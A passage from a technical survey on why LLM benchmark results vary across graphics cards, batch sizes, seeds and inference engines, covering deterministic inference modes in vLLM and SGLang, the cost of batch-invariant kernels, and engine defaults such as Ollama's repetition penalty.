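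LayerCast saves memory but not much time. Yuan and colleagues reported that full FP32 takes about twice as long as BF16, but Zhu and colleagues measured 4.2 to 13.1 times as long per token. NVIDIA's fastest multiplication units, called tensor cores, take 16-bit inputs, so calculating in FP32 loses most of their speed. Zhu and colleagues' method, HEAL, splits each 32-bit input into a 16-bit number and a 16-bit remainder and multiplies both on the tensor cores. In their tests, HEAL was as reproducible as FP32 and increased the time per token by 70% to 120%.

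Cooper and colleagues found two further weaknesses in LayerCast. The card has to read the temporary FP32 copies from memory, so LayerCast moves as much data as full FP32, and data movement usually limits generation speed. NVIDIA's software also still adds numbers in a different order on different cards. The results differ so little that the tokens usually match, but they are not guaranteed to.

All machines also have to store the weights in the same format to produce identical text. Du and colleagues stored TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, in BF16 and in FP16 and ran both versions with FP32 calculations. The two versions gave identical text for only 88% or 89% of the prompts, because the two formats had rounded the weights differently before the calculations began.

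### ReproFuse

Cooper and colleagues' own system, ReproFuse, fixes the order of addition in the linear layers. It converts BF16 weights to FP32 inside the card's processor while multiplying, so the card never has to write or read an FP32 copy. Four rules keep the result the same on every card:

- It uses only standard multiply-and-add instructions, which round identically on every card. Tensor cores round differently from one generation to the next, and NVIDIA does not document how.
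- It never searches for the fastest settings on the local card. When the researchers ran such a search on an A100, an L40S and an H100, all three cards chose the same settings for only three of nine matrix shapes.
- It divides long sums at fixed points and adds the parts in a fixed order.
- It keeps that order at any batch size from 1 to 64.

The researchers ran seven test multiplications on the three cards, each from a different NVIDIA generation. ReproFuse gave bit-identical results on all three cards in every test, while LayerCast did so in none. They then compared complete answers from three models on GSM8K, MATH500, AIME'24 and GPQA Diamond with greedy decoding, counting a question as divergent if its answer differed between any two cards.

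| Model | BF16, range over the four tests | LayerCast, worst test | ReproFuse, worst test |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 89–100% | 0.51% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31–87% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 71–100% | 0.51% | 0.08% |

These percentages correspond to outputs diverging on nine of about 6,100 questions with LayerCast and on one with ReproFuse. The ReproFuse divergence came from the attention code on the H100, and the final answer was the same on all three cards.

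ReproFuse's guarantee covers the linear layers, which do most of the arithmetic, but not attention, normalisation (which rescales values between layers) or the code that picks the token. The complete models' logits matched exactly at 98.4% of positions between the A100 and the L40S, but at only 9.6% when one of the cards was an H100. The tests used only NVIDIA cards, one at a time. Evaluators with small cards often keep part of a model on the computer's main processor, and *IsoMoE* (2026) notes that existing fixes do not cover models divided this way.

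ReproFuse's larger practical gain over LayerCast is speed, since LayerCast's answers already rarely diverged. ReproFuse finished the tests 1.17 to 1.43 times as fast as LayerCast on the A100 and H100, and 1.6 to 3.1 times as fast on the L40S. It also saved 1 to 1.4 GiB of memory on two of the models. It is still slower than ordinary inference because it does not use tensor cores. Compared with TF32, a tensor-core format with 10 fraction bits, its multiplications typically took 2.4 times as long during generation and 5.6 times as long while processing the prompt.

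In the same experiment, some differences between cards came from the prompt rather than the hardware. Llama 3.2's prompt template inserts the current date, so the cards received different prompts when a test ran past midnight. This alone made answers differ on up to 37.6% of questions, until the researchers set a fixed date.

### Average scores on NVIDIA, AMD and Intel

A much larger study found that average scores barely depended on the hardware. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested 35 open models on NVIDIA H200, AMD MI300X and Intel Gaudi3, processing 172 billion tokens. The models answered questions about documents that Roig's software had generated from a database, so the correct answers were known in advance. Some questions asked about people or facts that were not in the documents, to test whether a model would invent an answer. Roig ran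 each configuration eight times at each of four temperatures (0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1), using vLLM on every platform.

The table compares seven models at temperature 0, with documents of about 32,000 tokens.

| Model | H200 (%) | MI300X (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 97.01 | 97.40 | 0.39 |
| GLM 4.6 | 92.81 | 93.26 | 0.46 |
| GLM 4.5 Air | 92.15 | 91.24 | 0.91 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 89.80 | 90.54 | 0.75 |
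| Qwen3 235B | 89.26 | 90.20 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3 235B, FP8 weights | 87.97 | 88.21 | 0.24 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 79.98 | 79.64 | 0.34 |

Seven models also ran on Gaudi3, at temperature 1. Their scores differed between platforms by 0.2 to 1.45 points, with an average difference of 0.58, and the models ranked in the same order on both. Rates of invented answers differed more, by up to 2.6 points, but for Qwen3 235B two H200 servers differed from each other by almost as much.

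DeepSeek V3.1 was an exception. It scored 2 to 3 points higher on the H200 and, at temperature 0, invented answers 6.4% of the time on the H200 and 14.4% on the MI300X. Roig suspects the software caused the difference, because the vLLM version on the H200 servers was about two months newer. The version difference could also have hidden or enlarged small hardware effects in other models. Roig calls the platforms "statistically indistinguishable" but reports only the differences between them, without a significance test.

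Scores varied more with temperature than with hardware. The gap between a model's scores at its best and worst temperatures was 1.3 to 9.4 times the gap between its scores on the two platforms. This is partly because the range of scores across four temperatures is usually wider than the difference between two platforms, even without a real effect. If all the variation were noise, the ratio would be about 1.8, so DeepSeek V3's ratio of 9.4 is evidence of a temperature effect, but Qwen3 235B's 1.3 is not.

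Temperature 0 gave the highest accuracy in 54 of 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware. It also had the lowest rate of invented answers more often than chance would predict. Roig reports that higher temperatures reduced invented answers in most cases, based on one of them having the lowest rate in 53% of the combinations. But three of the four settings were above 0, so one of them would have had the lowest rate 75% of the time if temperature made no difference.

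The clearest disadvantage of temperature 0 appeared with long documents, where models more often repeated themselves until they reached the output limit. With documents of 128,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B did this in 14% of answers at temperature 0 and 2% at temperature 1. Loops like these may have contributed to the large differences in answer length that Yuan and colleagues found under greedy decoding.

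### How answers can diverge while averages agree

Roig compared scores and Yuan and colleagues also compared tokens, so the two studies do not conflict. As in Verma's prefix-caching experiment, an answer's wording can change without changing its mark, and changes in marks partly cancel out in the score. Du and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 100 GSM8K questions in BF16 and FP16 on the same card. The model got nine questions right only in BF16 and ten only in FP16, so 19% of the marks changed, but the score was 27% in BF16 and 28% in FP16. On HumanEval, 26.2% of the model's programs were identical in the two formats, but 97.6% of the problems had the same test result.

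The number of questions determines how well these changes cancel. If D answers switch between correct and incorrect, and each switch is equally likely to go either way, the total number of correct answers typically changes by √D. The next table applies the 19% rate to tests of different sizes.

| Questions | Marks that change | Typical change in the score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 6 | 8.0 |
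| 100 | 19 | 4.4 |
| 500 | 95 | 1.9 |
| 1,319 | 251 | 1.2 |

The same amount of instability can therefore move an AIME score by two or three problems and a full GSM8K score by about a point. Far fewer marks may change with other models. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got 66% of the GSM8K questions right with its own prompt template, and only 2% of its marks changed.

Changing hardware in this way affects scores much like changing the seed, but repeated greedy runs on one machine won't show the resulting variation. If two teams each test a different model once, on different cards, the difference between their scores includes this variation even when both teams can reproduce their own results exactly.

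*Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) ran a model with 1.7 billion weights on an RTX 5090 and an RTX PRO 6000, using software that keeps results independent of batch size. The two cards generated different tokens in 58% to 67% of the calls, but no configuration's accuracy changed by more than 1 point. Of 54 confidence intervals for the change, two excluded zero, about what chance would produce. None of the rechecked conclusions changed, though both cards belong to the same NVIDIA generation.

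Mixing cards can still add some variation. In *Toward Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026), the standard deviation of Qwen3-14B's scores on GPQA Diamond rose from 5.4 points on H800 cards alone to 6.8 on a mixture of cards, and the average fell from 61.7% to 60.1%. The averages on GSM8K and HumanEval fell by less than a point. In *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026), scores also shifted between the H100 and the L40, but the differences between inference engines remained.

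Changes in individual marks cancel out in the average only if the new hardware or format does not favor one kind of result. Du and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's BF16 and FP16 answers differed from the first token on every prompt, which occasional near-ties do not easily explain. They suspect that the model's training made it unusually sensitive to the number format. An evaluator can test whether such a change has shifted a model's average by comparing the two versions question by question and checking whether most of the changed marks moved in the same direction.

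## Batch size and deterministic inference

Even at temperature 0, the same machine can give different answers to the same prompt. Greedy decoding involves no random draw, but the other requests the machine is processing affect the rounding. Many evaluators choose this setting because they expect it to produce the same output every time, and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) notes that evaluation setups, judge models and regression tests still rely on this expectation.

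### Ten runs at temperature 0

*Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (Atil, Aykent and colleagues, 2024) tested whether GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B and Mixtral-8x7B give repeatable results under settings expected to be deterministic. Each model answered eight sets of 100 to 282 multiple-choice questions, with and without worked examples. The researchers ran each of these 80 conditions ten times, with temperature 0, top-p 1 and a fixed seed. On some tasks the highest and lowest of the ten scores were 5 to 15 points apart, and no model had repeatable accuracy on every task.

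The paper also reports a gap of about 70 points between "best possible" accuracy, which counts a question as correct if any of the ten runs got it right, and "worst possible" accuracy, which counts it only if all ten did. For Mixtral on college mathematics these were 75% and 3%, so 72 of the 100 questions were right in some runs and wrong in others. If the results on those questions varied independently, single-run scores would have a standard deviation of up to 4 points, and ten runs would typically span up to 13 points, far less than the 72-point gap. A 13-point span is close to the largest spreads in the study, so at temperature 0 this model was about as noisy as one that samples normally.

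All five models ran on hosted services, and the researchers could only guess why the results varied. When they ran Llama-3-8B on their own graphics cards, without speed optimisations such as batching, the results were deterministic.

### One prompt, a thousand times

In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traced the variation to batch size. The AI company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

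*LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers ran 350 chat requests one at a time, then again with six arriving per second. The two answers to a request usually matched for hundreds of tokens, and some pairs matched for all 512. After the first difference, most pairs had almost no more matching text.

Kernels, the small programs that a graphics card runs for each operation, normally combine their partial sums in a fixed order, whichever thread finishes first. When Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times, every result was identical to the last bit. This is evidence against a common explanation for varying outputs, which was that parallel threads add numbers in the unpredictable order in which they finish.

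The result did change with the number of rows. The lab multiplied one row by a matrix, first alone and then as the first of 2,048 rows. The other rows should make no difference, but the results differed by up to 1,669. The difference is large because the example adds 4,096 products of up to a million each, which almost cancel. Each version still gave the same result each time the lab repeated it.

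While a model is generating text, each request in the batch adds a row to these multiplications. A server therefore performs a different calculation for the same prompt depending on how many other requests it is handling. The outputs would be the same if all the requests and their timing were the same, but a single user cannot control the other users' requests.

### Why the batch changes the order of addition

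A large graphics card has over a hundred cores that work in parallel. With many rows to process, the fastest method is to give each core its own part of the result and have it compute each sum from start to finish. With few rows, this method would leave many cores idle. For example, a result of 1,024 by 1,024 numbers, divided into tiles of 128 by 128, provides work for only 64 cores. The software therefore splits each sum among several cores and adds their partial results at the end, which changes the order of addition.

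The software switches methods at particular batch sizes, so a larger batch does not necessarily cause a larger change. Verma ran one prompt on its own through Qwen3-8B, in batches of 8, 32 and 128 copies, and among 128 mixed prompts. Only the batch of 8 gave a different answer from the prompt run on its own, and the difference began at token 58.

Keeping the batch size constant does not always make a model's output deterministic. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) kept it fixed at values up to 16 and changed only the other prompts in the batch. With ordinary padding, which extends every prompt to the length of the longest in the batch, the unchanged prompt produced the same text in only 52.6% of the pairs of runs compared. Longer or shorter prompts elsewhere in the batch changed the shape of the data, which changed the order in which numbers were added.

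### Fixing the order in three operations

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention, the operations that add long lists of numbers, to make them batch-invariant. This means that other requests never affect how the card adds a given request's numbers.

**Normalisation** rescales each token's values using the average of their squares. In the batch-invariant version, one core always calculates the whole average for each token. This leaves some cores idle when the batch is small, but the operation is short.

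The lab's **matrix multiplication** kernel uses one configuration for every batch size and never splits a sum between cores. It uses the same tensor-core instruction throughout, because different instructions can add numbers in different orders. The kernel was about 20% slower than NVIDIA's standard library. Gond and colleagues measured a larger gap on a matrix from Llama-3.1-8B, where the lab's kernel reached at most 194 trillion operations per second and NVIDIA's reached 527 trillion.

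**Attention** is harder because it sums over all earlier tokens. The engine keeps their results in a cache, and some kernels process cached and new tokens separately. With blocks of 32 tokens, 80 cached tokens and 48 new ones take five blocks (three plus two), while 128 new tokens take four. The lab's version writes the new tokens to the cache first, then processes all the tokens as one list.

Attention also has to split this list between cores during generation, when each request has only one new token to process. Engines normally choose the number of pieces based on how much parallel work they need, so a list of 1,000 tokens might become four pieces of 250 at one moment and two of 500 at another. The lab instead fixed the piece size, giving three pieces of 256 and one of 232, so the boundaries are always in the same places.

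With these changes, all 1,000 requests about Feynman produced the same text. In a separate speed test, Qwen3-8B took 42 seconds to generate 1,000 short answers with the changes, compared with 26 seconds in ordinary vLLM.

### Deterministic modes in vLLM and SGLang

vLLM and SGLang now both offer batch invariance as an option. The details below come from vLLM's *Batch Invariance* and SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* documentation as of late 2026.

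| | vLLM | SGLang |
|---|---|---|
| How to turn it on | Set VLLM_BATCH_INVARIANT=1 | Start the server with --enable-deterministic-inference |
| NVIDIA cards | Compute capability 8.0 or higher | Default attention kernel depends on the card |
| Other hardware | AMD Instinct, Intel | AMD, Intel, Huawei Ascend |
| Main restriction | Beta; some matrix sizes unsupported on several cards | No prefix caching with the FlashInfer attention kernels |

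Support has widened since the modes first appeared. An earlier version of vLLM's *Batch Invariance* required an H100, H200, B100 or B200. The current version also allows the A100 and consumer cards from the RTX 30 series onwards. The tested models include versions of Llama 3, Qwen3 and gpt-oss, and three quantised Qwen3 models. SGLang's mode initially did not support mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their weights, but its documentation now gives an example with one.

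Tests support the guarantee. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) ran 50 trials under changing batch conditions. The normal mode gave up to 18 different outputs for one prompt, while the deterministic mode always gave one. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) varied the other requests, the prompt's position and the amount of cached text in up to 26 tests per model on four H100 cards. Both engines passed every test in deterministic mode but failed some with standard settings.

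Sampling needs a further step. Ordinary sampling software draws random numbers for the whole batch, so a request's draws can depend on its place in that batch. SGLang instead uses the seed to calculate a noise value for every candidate token, and chooses:

the token i with the largest value of (logit i / temperature + noise i)

If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, this rule picks each token with exactly the same probability as ordinary sampling. The noise no longer depends on the batch, so the same prompt and seed should give the same answer.

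Xin and colleagues found, however, that SGLang's seeded outputs changed in all 20 tests where one other request in the batch used greedy decoding or top-p. The outputs stayed the same when every request sampled with temperature. An evaluator who uses top-p or mixes settings should repeat a small batch before relying on deterministic mode.

vLLM's *Reproducibility* guarantees identical results only on the same hardware and the same version of vLLM, and Xin and colleagues describe a similar limit for their own system. To get identical results on a different type of card, an evaluator needs a method such as ReproFuse, which keeps the order of addition the same across card types.

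The number of cards can also affect the results, because each card adds up part of a sum before the cards combine their totals. Splitting the sum differently changes the order of addition. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) keeps the order the same with a fixed binary tree. Eight partial results, for example, always combine as ((1+2)+(3+4))+((5+6)+(7+8)). Two cards can each calculate half of this expression, or four cards can each calculate one pair, without changing the order.

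### What the modes cost

Measurements of the slowdown vary widely:

| Source | Engine and test | Time relative to normal mode |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | Modified vLLM, Qwen3-8B, one card | 1.6 |
| LMSYS | SGLang, Qwen3-8B, one H200 | 1.2–1.6 |
| Gond and colleagues | SGLang, 11 requests at once | 2.2 |
| Qi and colleagues | vLLM, Qwen3-8B and 14B, batches of four | 2.2–2.5 |
| Xin and colleagues | SGLang, Llama-3.1-8B, one H100 | 1.4–1.5 |
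| Xin and colleagues | SGLang, two larger models, four H100s | 1.6–6.3 |
| Xin and colleagues | vLLM, the same two models, four H100s | 2.8–10.3 |

These figures mix total time, throughput and time per token, so small differences between rows mean little. The largest slowdowns came from servers that received requests faster than they could answer them. Someone testing a small model on one card can expect an evaluation to take roughly 1.5 to 2.5 times as long with deterministic inference.

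Three research systems, including Detent and BlockLock, aim to reduce this slowdown. Detent, built by Xin and colleagues, keeps the fast kernels and fixes only the few values that determine which kernel the engine chooses. It had to fix six values for Llama-3.1-70B and added 4% to 17% to the time per token. BlockLock gives each prompt a row of fixed width in a batch of fixed size, so the kernels always receive data of the same shape. This slowed vLLM by 5% to 7%.

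LLM-42 generates text normally, then recalculates the tokens in fixed-size windows and goes back to the last matching token if it finds a difference. It suits servers where only a few requests need repeatable answers. When every request needs them, as in an evaluation, LLM-42 took four to five times as long as Detent in tests by Xin and colleagues. They used their own adaptation of LLM-42, which ran within about 1% of the original's speed in an online comparison.

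### One request at a time, or many together

A local user who sends one request at a time keeps the batch size at 1, which removes the main cause of variation. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026), a study of medical agents, repeated greedy requests 20 times in each of twelve conditions. When the requests ran one after another, all 20 answers matched in every condition. With other traffic on the machine, the answers differed in four of the twelve.

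However, even a request run alone can give different outputs. Qi and colleagues repeatedly ran one prompt through Qwen3-8B at batch size 1 on an H100 with NVIDIA's default cuDNN attention kernel, and got two or three different texts. At the 280th token, one logit changed from 24.625 to 24.5, a single BF16 step, and two candidate tokens swapped rank. Turning off that kernel made the runs identical. The lab's finding that kernels repeat exactly doesn't hold for every installation, but a local user can check theirs by generating a few dozen long answers twice and comparing them.

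Sending requests one at a time is also slow. In the test by Gond and colleagues, SGLang generated 845 tokens per second for ten simultaneous requests and 931 for eleven, or about 85 per request. If a lone request runs at about that speed, the 1,319 GSM8K questions, at 290 tokens per answer, would take about 75 minutes. Sending eleven at a time would take about 7 minutes in normal mode and 15 in deterministic mode. A user who wants repeatable answers and has a supported card is therefore usually better off batching requests in deterministic mode than sending them singly.

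Users who batch questions need deterministic mode only if their scores change too much without it. Xin and colleagues ran GSM8K with greedy decoding in ordinary SGLang, sending 8 questions at a time, 64 at a time, and all at once.

| Model | Questions with changed text | Questions with a changed answer | Scores at the three loads (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 790 | 33 | 93.71, 93.93, 94.01 |
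| Llama-3.1-70B | 484 | 16 | 94.69, 94.92, 94.62 |

The text changed on more than a third of the questions, but the score moved by no more than 0.3 points. With SGLang's deterministic mode, the models gave the same text at every load and scored 93.63% and 94.69%, so there is no sign that the mode makes them less accurate.

Results for other models can vary more between runs. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), up to 9.8% of GSM8K answers changed between correct and incorrect across greedy vLLM runs, and one configuration scored between 61.0% and 64.3%. Runs with llama.cpp showed no such changes. A model that solves about 60% of the questions probably has more borderline ones than a model that solves 94%. On two classification tests, at most 1.5% of answers changed between correct and incorrect in vLLM. The study found that long answers were the most sensitive to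 batching.

Submitting all the questions in one batch did not make the scores repeatable. The researchers got 62.3%, 63.7% and 63.3% when they ran the same configuration this way three times on an H100. An engine may still divide a large set of requests differently from one run to the next. For evaluations that do not use a server, vLLM has a setting, VLLM_ENABLE_V1_MULTIPROCESSING=0, that makes the scheduling deterministic without changing the kernels. The same questions in the same order should then form the same batches. But adding a question or changing the output limit can change the batches for all the others, so this setting is better for repeating an evaluation exactly than for comparing two versions of it.

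These controlled tests also suggest that batching was not the only cause of the variation in hosted models. Mixtral gave the same answer in all ten runs on only 7 of the 100 college mathematics questions. Changing the load in SGLang affected at most 2.5% of answers, although those tests used three runs and much stronger models. The hosted services may also have used different machines or software versions for different requests.

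### The argument over determinism

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) object in *Stochastic CHAOS* that deterministic inference hides a model's uncertainty from evaluators, because it reduces the model's probability distribution over answers to one answer per prompt. In their experiments, models that looked reliable on a standard prompt often failed on rewordings of it. Some abilities that appeared under sampling disappeared under greedy decoding, and rare harmful answers appeared only when the researchers drew many samples.

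Greedy decoding can also shift the average score. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites Miller's true-or-false example, in which lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 raises the expected score from 2/3 to 3/4 because the model then always gives its most likely answer. The new score is repeatable, but it no longer measures how often a sampled answer is correct.

These are good reasons not to judge a model by one greedy run, but weaker reasons to reject batch-invariant kernels. The kernels keep rounding consistent across batch sizes, and the evaluator can still sample at any temperature with as many seeds as needed. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer 2% of the time. A greedy run may never produce it, while 100 sampled runs have an 87% chance of producing it at least once. If those runs used recorded seeds in deterministic mode, the evaluator can reproduce the harmful answer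 exactly and investigate it.

Joshi and colleagues accept part of this reply. They call exact repeatability extremely valuable for debugging, regression tests and some scientific audits, but think that stable distributions and stable meaning should come first. Gond and colleagues point out that some software bugs appear only with particular batches, which makes them hard to find if the outputs keep changing. Xin and colleagues note that, for audits, anyone with the same setup can rerun a request and compare the output bit by bit. Hydari and Iqbal recommend seeded runs as diagnostic controls, to show whether a change in behavior came from the prompt, the software or the model. For systems expected to vary, they recommend measuring success rates over many runs.

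Much of the demand for deterministic modes comes from reinforcement learning, where one program generates answers and another uses them to update the model. Rounding differences between the two programs can destabilise training. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* removed these differences in a demonstration that ran 2.4 times slower than ordinary training. An evaluator who only wants an average score gains less from exact repeatability and may do better to use the extra time for more runs.

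### One seed is one draw

Hydari and Iqbal compare a seeded run to a Monte Carlo simulation, which uses random numbers to estimate a quantity. Fixing the seed makes the simulation repeatable, but its result is still only one of many possible results. R1-Distill-1.5B's scores on AIME'24 had a standard deviation of 5.9 points between seeds, so a single seeded score would typically differ from the average by about that much, even if another team could reproduce it exactly.

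*Same Patient, Different Order* calls five runs with the same seed "one draw repeated". An evaluator can easily do this by accident, because vLLM's seed defaults to 0 and SGLang's deterministic mode uses 42. Someone who runs the same evaluation five times without setting a seed may get five identical scores and wrongly conclude that the model has no run-to-run noise.

A list of seeds gives both repeatability and an error estimate:

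1. Choose the list before seeing any results, for example runs 1 to 10.
2. Run the whole benchmark once for each entry in deterministic mode.
3. Report the average score, the standard deviation between runs and the list itself, along with the engine version, card type and number of cards.

Suppose five runs score 61.0%, 63.5%, 60.5%, 62.0% and 63.0%. The average is 62.0%, the standard deviation is 1.27 points and the standard error is 1.27 / √5, or 0.57. With so few runs, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.78 instead of 1.96, which gives 62.0% ± 1.6. Another team with the same setup can reproduce all five scores, or check a single answer by rerunning one question with its seed. The interval covers only the variation between runs on these questions, not the variation from using a different sample of questions.

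Giving every question its own seed within a run is safer, such as 10,000 × run number + question number. If an engine calculates its noise only from the seed and the token's position, two questions with the same seed could receive the same noise, and their marks might not be independent. The standard deviation between whole runs would still reflect this dependence, but a formula that adds up each question's variance across runs would leave it out.

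Choosing the list of seeds in advance matters because a lucky seed is as repeatable as any other. A team that published only the best of ten R1-Distill-1.5B runs on AIME'24 would report a score about 9 points too high on average, and anyone who reproduced that run would get the same inflated score.

The same seeds also help test a change in the setup. If an evaluator reruns them on a new engine version, each answer starts from the same random draws, so any differences come from the software, provided the new version generates the draws in the same way. On another type of card, the tokens will often differ even with the same seeds, but the averages should still be close. For the five scores above, the prediction interval proposed by Blackwell and colleagues is ±2.2 points. If the second team's average falls outside it, the difference in card, software or settings may have affected more than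 the rounding.

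## Five inference engines running the same model

Two engines can give different outputs even when a deterministic mode makes each one repeat its own, because each has its own kernels, default settings and ways of handling the prompt. David Pape, Jonathan Evertz and Lea Schönherr measured how these differences affect benchmark scores in *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026).

The researchers ran five models on vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, LMDeploy and Ollama, with Hugging Face transformers as the reference. Every run used the same H100 card and software container, FP16 weights, greedy decoding and one request at a time. The researchers applied each model's prompt template themselves and sent the engine the finished text. The output limit was 32,768 tokens for reasoning models and 2,048 for the others. They ran each configuration with twelve seeds.

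The table gives the gap, in percentage points, between the highest and lowest average scores among the six engines. SimpleQA Verified is a set of short factual questions, and GPT-4o-mini marked the answers.

| Model | GSM8K | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | SimpleQA Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.38 | 4.08 | 3.19 | 0.40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.24 | 3.54 | 5.14 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.09 | 5.30 | 2.57 | 0.38 |
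| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 16.60 | 8.59 | 5.71 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3 Thinking 30B | 0.38 | 3.45 | 5.71 | 1.37 |

Only two of the twenty gaps exceed 10 points, and both come mainly from Ollama:

| GSM8K score (%) | transformers | llama.cpp | SGLang | vLLM | LMDeploy | Ollama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 78.47 | 78.24 | 78.24 | 78.32 | 73.54 | 61.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.23 | 84.15 | 84.23 | 83.85 | 84.53 | 74.30 |

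Without Ollama and LMDeploy, the scores for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B lie within 0.23 points of each other, or three questions out of 1,319.

GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so sampling alone can shift a model's score by several points. The numbers of runs that Sun and colleagues calculated for this test imply a standard deviation of 2.3 to 3.2 points between sampled runs of one model, and six runs would typically span 6 to 8 points. Most of the gaps between engines are smaller than that, so changing the engine altered the score on this test about as much as changing the seed would in ordinary sampling.

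### Why twelve runs do not reveal the difference

Under greedy decoding the seed should have no effect, so the twelve runs mainly tested whether each engine gives the same results every time. Ollama's scores never changed across the twelve seeds on GSM8K, GPQA Diamond or LiveCodeBench, and neither did SGLang's. vLLM's scores varied more, with a standard deviation of 2.56 points for Qwen3 Thinking 30B on GPQA Diamond, even though it handled one request at a time. All the engines varied slightly on SimpleQA Verified, where the judge model may have caused some of the variation.

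R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 61.87% on Ollama twelve times in a row. An evaluator with only those runs would calculate a standard error of zero and have no reason to suspect that the model scored about 78% on four other engines.

Sampling would not expose the problem either. Suppose an engine shifts a model's score by a fixed offset. For a fixed set of N questions and R runs, the average squared error is then:

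squared error = offset² + run variance / (N × R)

More runs shrink only the second term. With a run variance of 0.1, the standard error on GSM8K is 0.9 points for one run and 0.25 for twelve, but the evaluator would get a narrow interval around the wrong score. Pape and colleagues recommend reporting the variation within an engine separately from the differences between engines. Evaluators need a second engine to measure those differences.

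It is harder to say which engine is right. The transformers library had the best average rank over the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, 2.83 out of 6, but it ranked first outright in only seven. If all six engines were equally good and the combinations were independent, the best average rank would still be about 3.0 by chance. vLLM had the best average rank when the researchers left out either GSM8K or Qwen3 Thinking 30B. An offset is clearly an error only when someone can trace it to a setting the evaluator did not intend.

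### Two defaults behind the largest gaps

The researchers looked for such settings by changing one feature at a time, using three of the models on GSM8K and GPQA Diamond.

One cause was an extra start token. Many models use a special token to mark the start of the text, and their prompt templates already include it. Ollama added a second one, even with its "raw" option on, which is meant to pass the prompt through unchanged. LMDeploy did the same for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Qwen3 4B was unaffected because its template has no start token.

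The other was Ollama's repetition penalty of 1.1. A repetition penalty makes recently used tokens less likely by dividing their logits by the penalty, or multiplying them if they are negative. Mathematical reasoning is especially vulnerable because it has to repeat numbers and symbols. Suppose the correct next token in a calculation is a digit that has already appeared, with a logit of 22, while an unused token has a logit of 21. The penalty lowers the digit's logit to 20, so greedy decoding picks the wrong token. That shift of 2 is more than 30 times as large as the change from switching graphics cards in BF16, which typically altered the gap between the top two logits by 0.06.

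The table gives the change in score after the researchers removed each default.

| Engine and default removed | Model | GSM8K (points) | GPQA Diamond (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama, extra start token | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | +7.35 | +2.02 |
| Ollama, extra start token | Llama 3.1 8B | +8.34 | +4.55 |
| LMDeploy, extra start token | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | +4.70 | 0 |
| Ollama, repetition penalty | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | +11.67 | +1.52 |
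| Ollama, repetition penalty | Llama 3.1 8B | +1.67 | +2.02 |
| Ollama, repetition penalty | Qwen3 4B | 0 | 0 |

These corrections account for nearly all of the large gaps on GSM8K. Removing the start token brings LMDeploy to 78.24%, the same score as SGLang and llama.cpp. For Llama 3.1 8B on Ollama, adding both gains to the original score gives 84.31%, compared with 84.23% for transformers. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the same calculation gives 80.89%, which is higher than any engine's score, so the two effects probably overlap.

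R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored lower on GPQA Diamond with Ollama than with transformers, and wrote over 9,000 fewer tokens per answer. The penalty may also explain the shorter answers, because this model tends to repeat itself under greedy decoding and a penalty can break a loop that would otherwise run to the output limit.

### Defaults that change with the version

The penalty result applies to Ollama 0.13.5. Intel's *Release Notes* (2026) show that one Intel application was using Ollama 0.40.12 by November. Ollama's *Modelfile Reference* now gives a default of 1.0, which turns the penalty off, so repeating the experiment with a current version would probably not produce the same 16.6-point gap.

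Related programs still list different values:

| Setting, if the user leaves it out | llama.cpp | Ollama | Docker Model Runner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition penalty | off | off (formerly 1.1) | 1.1 |
| Top-p | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Min-p | 0.05 | off | 0.05 |
| Context size (tokens) | 4,096 | 2,048 | not listed |
| Seed | random | 0 | not listed |

The context sizes come from Debian's manual page for llama.cpp and from Ollama's reference. The random seed for llama.cpp comes from the *llm sampling parameters guide*. The last column comes from Docker's *Configuration options*, which lists its values as llama.cpp's defaults, but two of them differ from llama.cpp's help text. Either Docker changes the settings or its page is wrong, so a user has to set them explicitly to be sure of their values.

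The context size is the number of tokens the model can use when it generates the next one. A limit of 2,048 leaves room for a typical GSM8K answer of about 290 tokens, but not for a 10,000-token answer from a reasoning model. Pape and colleagues avoided this problem by setting the context to 4,096 tokens for ordinary models and 34,816 for reasoning models.

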